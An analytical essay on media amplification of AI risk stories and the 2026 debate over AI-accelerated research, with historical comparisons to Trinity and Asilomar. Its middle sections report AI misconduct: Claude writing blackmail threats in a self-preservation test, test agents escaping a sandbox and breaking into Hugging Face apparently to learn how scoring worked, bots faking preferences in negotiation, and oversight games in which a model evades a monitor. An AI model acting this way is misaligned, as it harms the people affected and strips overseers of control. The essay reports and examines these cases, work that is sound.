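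Even careful articles also changed the target of the blackmail, who was an invented engineer at an invented company. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) noted that the emails were fictional but said they were about the model's "creators". A year later, *Root-Cause Analysis* described Claude as trying to blackmail "its own developers". Readers of either version could easily imagine Claude threatening Anthropic's staff.

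Anthropic published the set-up together with the result, so there was no later correction whose timing could be measured. Readers could usually find out that the company was fictional if they read past the headlines, which many people don't do.

### What readers were left asking

| Story | Detail that dropped out | Who passed it on | Question left with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Facebook wanted bots that spoke to people | Facebook, Co.Design, Inquisitr, Tech Times, IANS, newspapers | Are machines taking over? |
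| Drone | There had been no simulation | Hamilton, his hosts, Twitter users, news sites | Is Skynet here already? |
| Blackmail | The company and the engineer were invented | Anthropic, technology and business sites | Will a chatbot blackmail its makers? |

The first two questions are real headings from 2017 and 2023, and the third is a guess at what someone who read only The Decoder's headline would ask.

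Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to amplify a message. References to Skynet amplified the chatbot and drone stories by adding an ending, human extinction, that wasn't part of the events. The Sun went further and put pictures of frightening androids in its article about chatbots bargaining over hats.

Repetition also helped, because people believe a claim more readily when it reaches them from several sources. An Indian reader who saw the chatbot story in three newspapers would not have known that all three had copied one agency. Passing a story along may be enough to distort it, even when no editor is trying to attract readers. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew.

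Each story could have prompted more useful questions. Facebook's researchers had found that scoring a bot on how good its deals are doesn't keep it speaking English, and people could have asked what else designers forget to include in the score. Hamilton's story illustrates Wiener's problem of a machine given slightly the wrong goal. Readers of the Claude report could have asked which safeguards a company needs before it gives such a model access to its email.

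### When a distorted story is about something real

People who worry about AI can fairly reply that the danger may be real even if a headline is wrong. Kasperson and colleagues would partly agree. They rejected the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts, because technical estimates also leave out things people reasonably care about, such as whether they trust those in charge. Their framework is therefore poorly suited to judging when the public is too frightened. But whether the Air Force ran a simulation is a question of fact, and the story was wrong to report that it had.

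Of the three stories, the 2017 chatbot story gave the least reason for alarm at the time. Batra said that agents inventing languages was a well-established area of research, and the team already knew how to prevent it. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes a similar alarm about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents had appeared to ask for private channels. Batra thought people were again seeing intentions where there was a mechanical explanation. According to Kahn, two of the three most widely shared screenshots came from accounts linked to people selling AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

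Kahn nevertheless thinks future agents could develop private ways of communicating that people would struggle to monitor, if developers let them keep learning by trial and error while they work together. The 2017 bots had drifted from English through that kind of learning. They also sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a concession, though nobody had programmed them to do that. Quartz's reporter suggested at the time that this finding deserved more attention than the drift from English.

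The blackmail test is the hardest of these cases to dismiss, because Claude did produce the threats. The testers supplied the motive and the secret, but eWEEK's account doesn't mention any request for blackmail. Anthropic also reported that every version of the model it tested "can be made to act inappropriately in service of goals related to self-preservation". A contrived test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur outside the test.

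It can't establish that Claude wanted to survive. *Root-Cause Analysis* attributes the behaviour to stories about evil AI in Claude's training text, and reports that Anthropic has since changed its training to counter this. Kahn suspects something similar of the agents on Moltbook, whose training text probably also included coverage of the 2017 chatbots. Batra called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". If the training text explains Claude's behaviour, Claude may have been imitating a role that appeared there many times. But a model with access to real email could send a threat whether or not it meant it, and AI agents did break into real companies' systems in 2026.

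The exaggerated headlines about Claude were therefore wrong about what had happened, but they pointed to a problem that its makers took seriously enough to investigate. Dismissing the whole report because the engineer was fictional would also have been a mistake.

### How common such distortion is

These three stories can't show how often news about AI goes wrong. They are famous because the reporting changed the facts so much, and two of them are well documented because fact-checkers looked for the source. Accurate articles rarely get such attention. The content analyses of whole articles found mostly moderate coverage, so these cases may well be exceptions, but a few such stories can reach more people than hundreds of sober reports.

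To measure how often the press exaggerates AI findings, researchers could draw a random sample of technical reports on AI, collect every article about each one, and have coders compare the headline and text with the original. They could also compare how many people opened each article and each correction to see whether corrections reach fewer readers. The sample would have to include worrying findings that the press ignored or played down. Kasperson and colleagues expected the people and institutions that pass on information about a risk to weaken some signals as well as strengthen others, citing smoking and radon in homes as serious dangers that had caused too little alarm.

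## The alarm of autumn 2026 and the evidence behind it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Over the next five months, researchers warned of extinction, the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and two reports estimated how much AI was speeding up its own development. Public statements that autumn included descriptions of actual events, inferences from those events, and personal estimates of the future, and news reports often didn't distinguish between them.

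### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sealed environment. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation that the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off during the test and that engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. Ball writes that OpenAI's staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. This suggests that the system remained controllable but that the company was careless in running it.

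The agents' escape and the break-in are documented, but the agents' motive, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked, is an inference. The evaluation group METR investigated the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration" and published its findings on 26 August, according to METR's *Featured Research*. The claim that a more capable system would do the same and resist being switched off is a forecast. Broad and Metz (2026) point out in the New York Times article *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* that companies can simply shut down today's AI systems when they go rogue.

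In November the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) got even a basic fact wrong when it reported that Hugging Face's own agents had hacked the company's platform.

A Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, dates the wider public's alarm from this break-in. But when Gallup asked Americans in July and August to name the country's main problem, hardly anyone said technology, so the alarm had probably not spread far before September.

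### The second week of September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. His thread received more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

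According to Bode's *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months. He could speak with some authority about the mood inside two companies. But when CNN asked him how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which was already widely known. Ball complained that he himself could have made up the same answer without inside knowledge.

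Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then backed him, estimating a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. This was a personal judgement, broadly in line with what some other researchers believe, but Ball was right that few people seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at the number.

Better-known researchers soon supported the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016. Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By November he had joined OpenAI's board and was more specific. Mother Jones reports that, speaking for himself, he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people, or someone or something would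 overthrow the government. Unlike most forecasts of extinction, this one can be checked in May 2027, but if neither event has happened by then, that won't show his estimate was unreasonable, because he said only that there was a "reasonable chance".

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Amodei's essay is harder to classify than Hubinger's number because it was a judgement about policy from someone who could see internal measurements of his company's progress that the public couldn't.

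Politicians had to respond without that information. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were giving such warnings. Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. Both men were deciding whom to trust, and neither based his position on a new finding about what AI could do.

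On the day of the accord, Reuters reported on video statements that the nonprofit Palisade Research had collected from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The speakers insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". His estimate, like Hubinger's, was a judgement about something nobody can observe. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI described something he could see at work, saying the companies were racing one another "kind of blindfolded".

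### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Coxon's accusation depended partly on whether AI was already speeding up AI development. METR published the most detailed outside answer on 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and interviews with researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026).

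METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI created the index to combine results from many tests into one score. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4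 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the index might have underrated Anthropic's older models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this figure was. On that guess, if the pace did double and the effects of the causes add up, Anthropic would, even without help from AI, have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

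Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Both figures could still be roughly right. If AI makes half the steps in a project 12 times faster and doesn't change the other half, the project takes 54 percent of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

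Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

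Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His argument has some force, because a warning that AI is moving too fast should not speed it up, but a company that only wanted to protect its secrets would make the same argument.

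### Whether METR was independent enough

Anthropic's own public account had been less alarming than METR's. In August the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in its private report. Its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

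METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press article published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

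Critics doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needed. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. According to Mother Jones, one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time.

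METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The redactions are a more serious weakness than the social ties, because readers could allow for a possible bias if they had the data.

### OpenAI's smaller effect

OpenAI published a report on its own research on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so these gains may not come only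 from better models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the agents success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers still credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. Some of those working on the first stage of training for the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

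OpenAI's researchers used these agents more and more. In mid-August, the typical researcher who used coding agents used just over $600 worth a day at OpenAI's customer prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October, the typical researcher's daily figure was $2,400.

Yet progress in OpenAI's models had hardly sped up. On the company's internal version of Epoch's index, the models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 1.17 times Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

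| | METR on Anthropic | OpenAI on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 5 November 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Since August 2025 |
| Compared with | Anthropic's own earlier rate | Epoch's general trend since late 2024 |
| Result | 1.9 times as fast | About 1.17 times as fast |
| Main weakness | Most of the key evidence redacted | The company measured itself |

The two results are closer than they look. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI's figure measures the company's recent progress against a trend for leading models in general. A company that started slowly and then caught up would score well on the first comparison but not on the second. METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, is closer to OpenAI's.

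OpenAI's baseline also covers a period of fast progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models began to appear in late 2024, so the 14 points already include much of that acceleration.

OpenAI's average could also obscure a recent change. It starts in August 2025 and covers more than a year, but the agents' working time per researcher had grown elevenfold since May. If the agents made a large difference only from the summer onwards, the average would barely show it. Alternatively, the extra activity may have produced little. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that more research activity does not by itself establish faster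 scientific progress.

The companies may also simply differ. Together, the reports make it fairly likely that AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026, but the size of the speedup is very uncertain, anywhere from a modest gain to a doubling or more. Better measurements may be slow to come. METR reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

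### From a doubling to a runaway

Many of the most alarmed people worried less about a doubling than about the runaway self-improvement that might follow it, which I. J. Good described in 1965. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, and therefore saw a significant risk of still faster acceleration. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

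One doubling in the pace of research can't show that better models will keep accelerating it. Suppose a better model doubles the pace, but the next improvement of the same size raises it by only a tenth. Progress would stay fast but would no longer accelerate much. Researchers would need to know how much each gain in ability speeds up the next, and neither report had a firm figure for that.

Klainerman, a mathematician, doubts that AI systems can sustain their own improvement. He accepts that some programs already improve parts of the software they run on. But he compares attempts at sustained self-improvement to attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have produced many of the components, but after seventy years they still can't get those components to sustain one another. He also argues that great scientific advances change the framework in which people work,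 and that a machine trained to score well within one framework has no obvious way to invent another.

The analogy shows that having the parts isn't the same as having the whole, but it doesn't show that the whole is out of reach. AI companies can also go much faster while their systems still need human help. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, yet METR estimated that the pace had doubled. Klainerman's argument applies to the runaway version of the fear, but hardly to the slower version.

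### The encryption warnings

In late November, attention shifted to information security. According to a column on TechCentral.ie, the Guardian reported that AI companies were holding back a "bombshell" that could disrupt the security of banks and governments within months. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, then said that recent AI developments companies had privately disclosed to it posed "a significant threat" to information security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cloudflare and Google's parent company were among the firms behind an open letter urging organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

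Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that existing computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Experts had expected a useful quantum computer to break some of the older methods one day, but the new fear was that AI would break them first.

The companies had not shown the public what they had observed, so the public again had to trust people who had seen the evidence. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in METR's report, since publishing a way to break encryption would help criminals use it. The warning was also much more practical than the ones in September, because it named a particular danger and told organisations what to replace.

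Even so, people quickly read more into it. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency". The TechCentral.ie columnist linked the warnings to official British advice to store bottled water and tinned food, but offered no evidence that AI was the reason for it.

### What reporters asked

Sanchis's count of AI storylines stopped in June, so it can't show which questions dominated the autumn's coverage. People who followed that coverage mostly had similar impressions of it. Kate Devlin of King's College London told Ball that the posts by Coxon and Hubinger had received huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". Bode described a week of hysteria about doomsday, in which the press hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation. According to the subheading of *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), in the Irish Times, readers were "uncomfortably short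 on answers". All three are critics, and they may have remembered the worst examples.

The headlines were about whether AI would kill everyone and whether companies should slow down. Fewer people asked what had gone wrong at OpenAI in July, although Mitchell's answer, that the company "did not have proper security measures in place", is much easier to check than Hubinger's figure of 10 percent.

Reporters did take up harder questions in November. The Associated Press, Infobae and Mother Jones all said that Anthropic had removed key evidence from METR's report. Mother Jones also asked who could inspect an AI company. It found that access for groups like METR still depended on the companies' own policies, which it considered far from the standards of independence that apply to bank examiners. METR's report had come out while the news was full of the midterm elections, so these articles may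 well have reached fewer people than Coxon's thread.

According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had changed, giving outsiders a measurement they could follow over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI called on other companies to publish their figures and proposed using them to judge how fast the field was moving. Such a figure will probably get little press coverage, but regulators who wanted to pace AI development would need something like it.

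### Four explanations of the alarm

Some people see the alarm as a late reaction to real events. Researchers had worried about losing control of AI for years while most people ignored them. Then agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, so it makes sense that some people became more worried. Some experts changed their minds too. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, so its report did not simply confirm what the team already believed. These events explain the timing of the alarm better than they explain the claim of extinction, since people could still have stopped the agents.

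Others think the fear is older than the technology. "The discussion has a frame, and it is a very particular frame," Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Broad and Metz. He said the frame was in place before deep learning, the method behind modern AI, took off. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when many of these ideas took shape. He thinks too many people interpret every event through a story they have been telling for over a decade. If a polite chatbot is taken to be hiding its intentions and a rude one to be revealing them, no chatbot's behavior could count as evidence against the story.

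An old idea can still be right. Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a goal slightly different from the one people wanted, and OpenAI's agents did more or less that. DeMoss and Korman's argument is more useful as a warning about method. Anyone who says the break-in supports the extinction story should also be able to say what evidence would have counted against that story.

Bode explains the alarm as serving the companies. He argues that the press's obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem, that the agencies meant to protect the American public no longer function. In his account, Sam Altman and Elon Musk used the fear to support their claim that the industry needs to slow down. According to Ball, Jack Stilgoe of University College London has similarly said that warnings of extinction may hide the real dangers, whether or not anyone means them to. Ball adds that such warnings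 can help sell the technology, since anything able to wipe out civilisation must be very powerful.

This criticism has some merit. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and both it and OpenAI launched new models in the month their leaders called for a slower pace. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, said their version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot", and that a company doing something very dangerous should just slow down. A voluntary slowdown also lets the companies decide what counts as slowing down.

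But METR says Anthropic understated its power in August, which a company trying to advertise that power would be unlikely to do. Reuters reported that Anthropic also planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence either way because companies have legal reasons to tell investors about every danger they can think of. And if alarm were good for the whole industry, Huang should have welcomed it. Companies can profit from a fear they didn't invent, so Bode's argument is stronger on how executives used the alarm than on where it came from, and it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

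Bode is less fair to the people who gave the warnings. He writes that Coxon expects software to gain human-level awareness and destroy humanity. Klainerman's account of the same thread mentions self-improving superintelligence but not awareness, and the argument doesn't depend on it. The TechCentral.ie columnist, also a sceptic, puts it better, writing that the serious pioneers fear machines that could do great harm simply by not caring about people.

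Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but thinks the alarm is misdirected. He wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, the theft of artists' work and deepfakes in elections. Oren Etzioni, the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, similarly said in the New York Times that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping and killing millions, he would worry about the virus.

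Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that readers who worry about extinction stop caring about such harms. Ball's better argument is about responsibility. News reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as though it were a criminal, and Amodei wrote about agents as if they were a natural phenomenon like a virus. A report that OpenAI commissioned gave the agents job titles such as "recruiters". Such descriptions make it easy to forget that people at OpenAI set up the test, removed the safeguards and failed to monitor it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this language changes whom readers blame, though the experiment would be simple.

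### Whether the evidence had caught up

By November, technical evidence supported some of the headlines but not others. There was reasonable evidence for Coxon's claim that AI companies were using AI to build better AI, and some evidence that this made them faster. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that agents could get out of a badly secured test. No published evidence supported a particular probability of extinction, whether within ten years or six months. Etzioni and Hubinger had access to the same public facts about the break-in but came to opposite conclusions about how far away the danger was.

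The most alarmed people can't have been afraid merely because they didn't understand the technology. Hinton helped to invent it, and Coxon, Hubinger, Nanda and Christiano had all worked on it. Ball thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators. He is right that building language models doesn't teach anyone how a civilisation would collapse, but it does teach them how well companies test and contain their systems, the subject of several of the warnings.

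They were also a rather small group. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. A warning shared by people who know each other well is weaker evidence than one that the same number of strangers reached separately. Cotra nevertheless agreed with METR's critics, one of whom had written that its report on Anthropic left out too much, about what was missing. She said the debate most urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

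## Earlier fears that scientists could examine: the atmosphere, engineered genes and particle colliders

Cotra's complaint that the AI debate lacks concrete evidence would not apply to every fear of catastrophe. Physicists and biologists have several times found ways to investigate fears, their own or other people's, that an experiment might do enormous harm. People who write about AI often mention these episodes, sometimes inaccurately. In a comment under the 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, Alex Zhao of OpenAI wrote that people on the Manhattan Project, America's wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran their test anyway. The physicists had worried mainly about nitrogen, and those who did the calculations had stopped worrying well before the test.

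### Igniting the atmosphere, 1942–46

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Such a bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but its heat might also make light nuclei fuse, releasing more energy. If fusing nitrogen heated the neighbouring air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, the reaction could spread around the planet.

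*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) reproduces an interview with Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, he soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, in a report known as LA-602. It is unclear how closely the report follows the wartime calculations. A fire keeps burning only if it produces heat at least as fast as it loses heat, so the physicists asked whether burning nitrogen could ever do that.

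They deliberately exaggerated the energy gained. They assumed that every fusion of two nitrogen nuclei released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of one of the more energetic of several possible reactions. (Burning a molecule of fuel releases a few electronvolts.) They also assumed that nuclei fused almost every time they collided with enough energy.

Most of the energy loss comes from electrons. Fusion products share their energy with nearby nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. When fast electrons swerve past nuclei, they give off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes without heating the surrounding air.

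Konopinski, Marvin and Teller then divided the energy loss by the energy gain at each temperature. The ratio was very large at low temperatures and fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Since the air would always lose energy faster than it gained it, the reaction would die out.

No bomb could heat enough air to reach the margin of 1.6, thin as that sounds for the survival of life on Earth. The hot region would have to be about 57 metres in radius, because the fusion products would fly out of a smaller one before heating it. Heating that much air would take all the energy from completely fissioning about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, and at most 1 percent of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The Trinity bomb, the first tested, fissioned about one kilogram. A larger fireball would not make ignition easier, because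 although radiation would take longer to escape, it would draw still more energy from the electrons on the way out. Physicists call this process inverse Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton.

The physicists did not need to know precisely how nitrogen behaves, because wherever they were unsure they chose the more dangerous assumption, and the reaction still failed. They nevertheless called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

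### The disputed three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. The science writer Philip Ball reports in Nautilus that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller, and describes it as the result of a calculation rather than a limit.

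Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. LA-602 contains a ratio of losses to gains, which isn't a probability. Ball also doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Some physicists in 1945 may have been less certain than Bethe was in hindsight. That October, Teller wrote that the first test had carried more risk than a future hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the earlier test sound riskier. According to Bethe, Compton had never seen the calculations and went on worrying.

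The knowledge-deficit model fits this episode unusually well. A Nobel laureate who hadn't seen the calculations was worried, but the physicists who had worked through them were calm. The public couldn't react at all because the whole project was secret. A few scientists and officials decided to go ahead, and the government kept LA-602 classified until 1973, according to Nautilus.

Secrecy was also risky. Before an underwater nuclear test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned that people might turn against science altogether if they later learned that scientists had been casual about such a danger.

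### A Compton constant for AI

In May 2025 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he estimated a 90 percent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said of the companies. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

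Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT had tried to measure part of the problem. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), language models played games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or stop a "Houdini". The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and estimated how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability. They then calculated what would happen if people used a trusted model to supervise a somewhat stronger one, which would supervise a stronger one still, in a chain that works only if every step succeeds.

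With a gap of 400 rating points between the first supervisor and the strongest model, the chain succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debating game, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent in a game of hiding flaws in code, and 9.4 percent in a simulated escape from an AI company. The last three results imply failure rates of 86 to 91 percent, close to Tegmark's 90 percent, although the newspaper article doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

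Those games can't assess AI's threat to humanity the way LA-602 assessed the risk of igniting the atmosphere's nitrogen. The researchers acknowledge that playing the part of an escaping AI differs significantly from escaping, and in their simulation another language model decided whether the escape had worked. A failure to supervise a system also might not cause a catastrophe, since the system might do nothing harmful. No tested theory supplies the steps needed to infer humanity's fate from a score in a game.

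Physicists could also assume the worst at every point and still show that the air wouldn't burn. If we assume the worst about a superintelligence, that it seeks power and can take it, catastrophe follows from the assumptions. Nobody has found a limiting factor, like the energy lost to radiation, that would prevent the catastrophe even under those assumptions.

*Big bang, low bar* argues that this difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks often have to rely on imprecise expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason for companies to publish their reasoning about loss of control, including the weakest steps, but a much weaker reason to trust the percentage they arrive at.

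Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies, such as a chance of less than one in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. But engineers can check that figure against decades of reactor operation. The constant's name is also somewhat ironic, because if Bethe was right, the decision to test the bomb never depended on a probability.

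### Engineered genes, 1973–79

Biologists had nothing like LA-602 when they began to worry in the 1970s about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

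By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a fairly easy way to join pieces of DNA and have bacteria copy them. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into them. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

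About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They couldn't calculate the danger, so they agreed to match the precautions to their best guess at it. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

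The public knew far more than it had in 1945. Journalists attended Asilomar. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, the city council held televised hearings that summer. Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked scientists to guarantee that there was no risk at all, which none could do, and well-known Harvard scientists testified on both sides. The council asked for a pause and appointed a board of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse, an engineer and a businessman. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. The council made the recommendation law the following month.

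Cambridge shows that alarmed people without technical training don't always demand a ban. But it is only one city, and it was full of universities. Its board also had time to question the experts, unlike someone reading headlines about AI.

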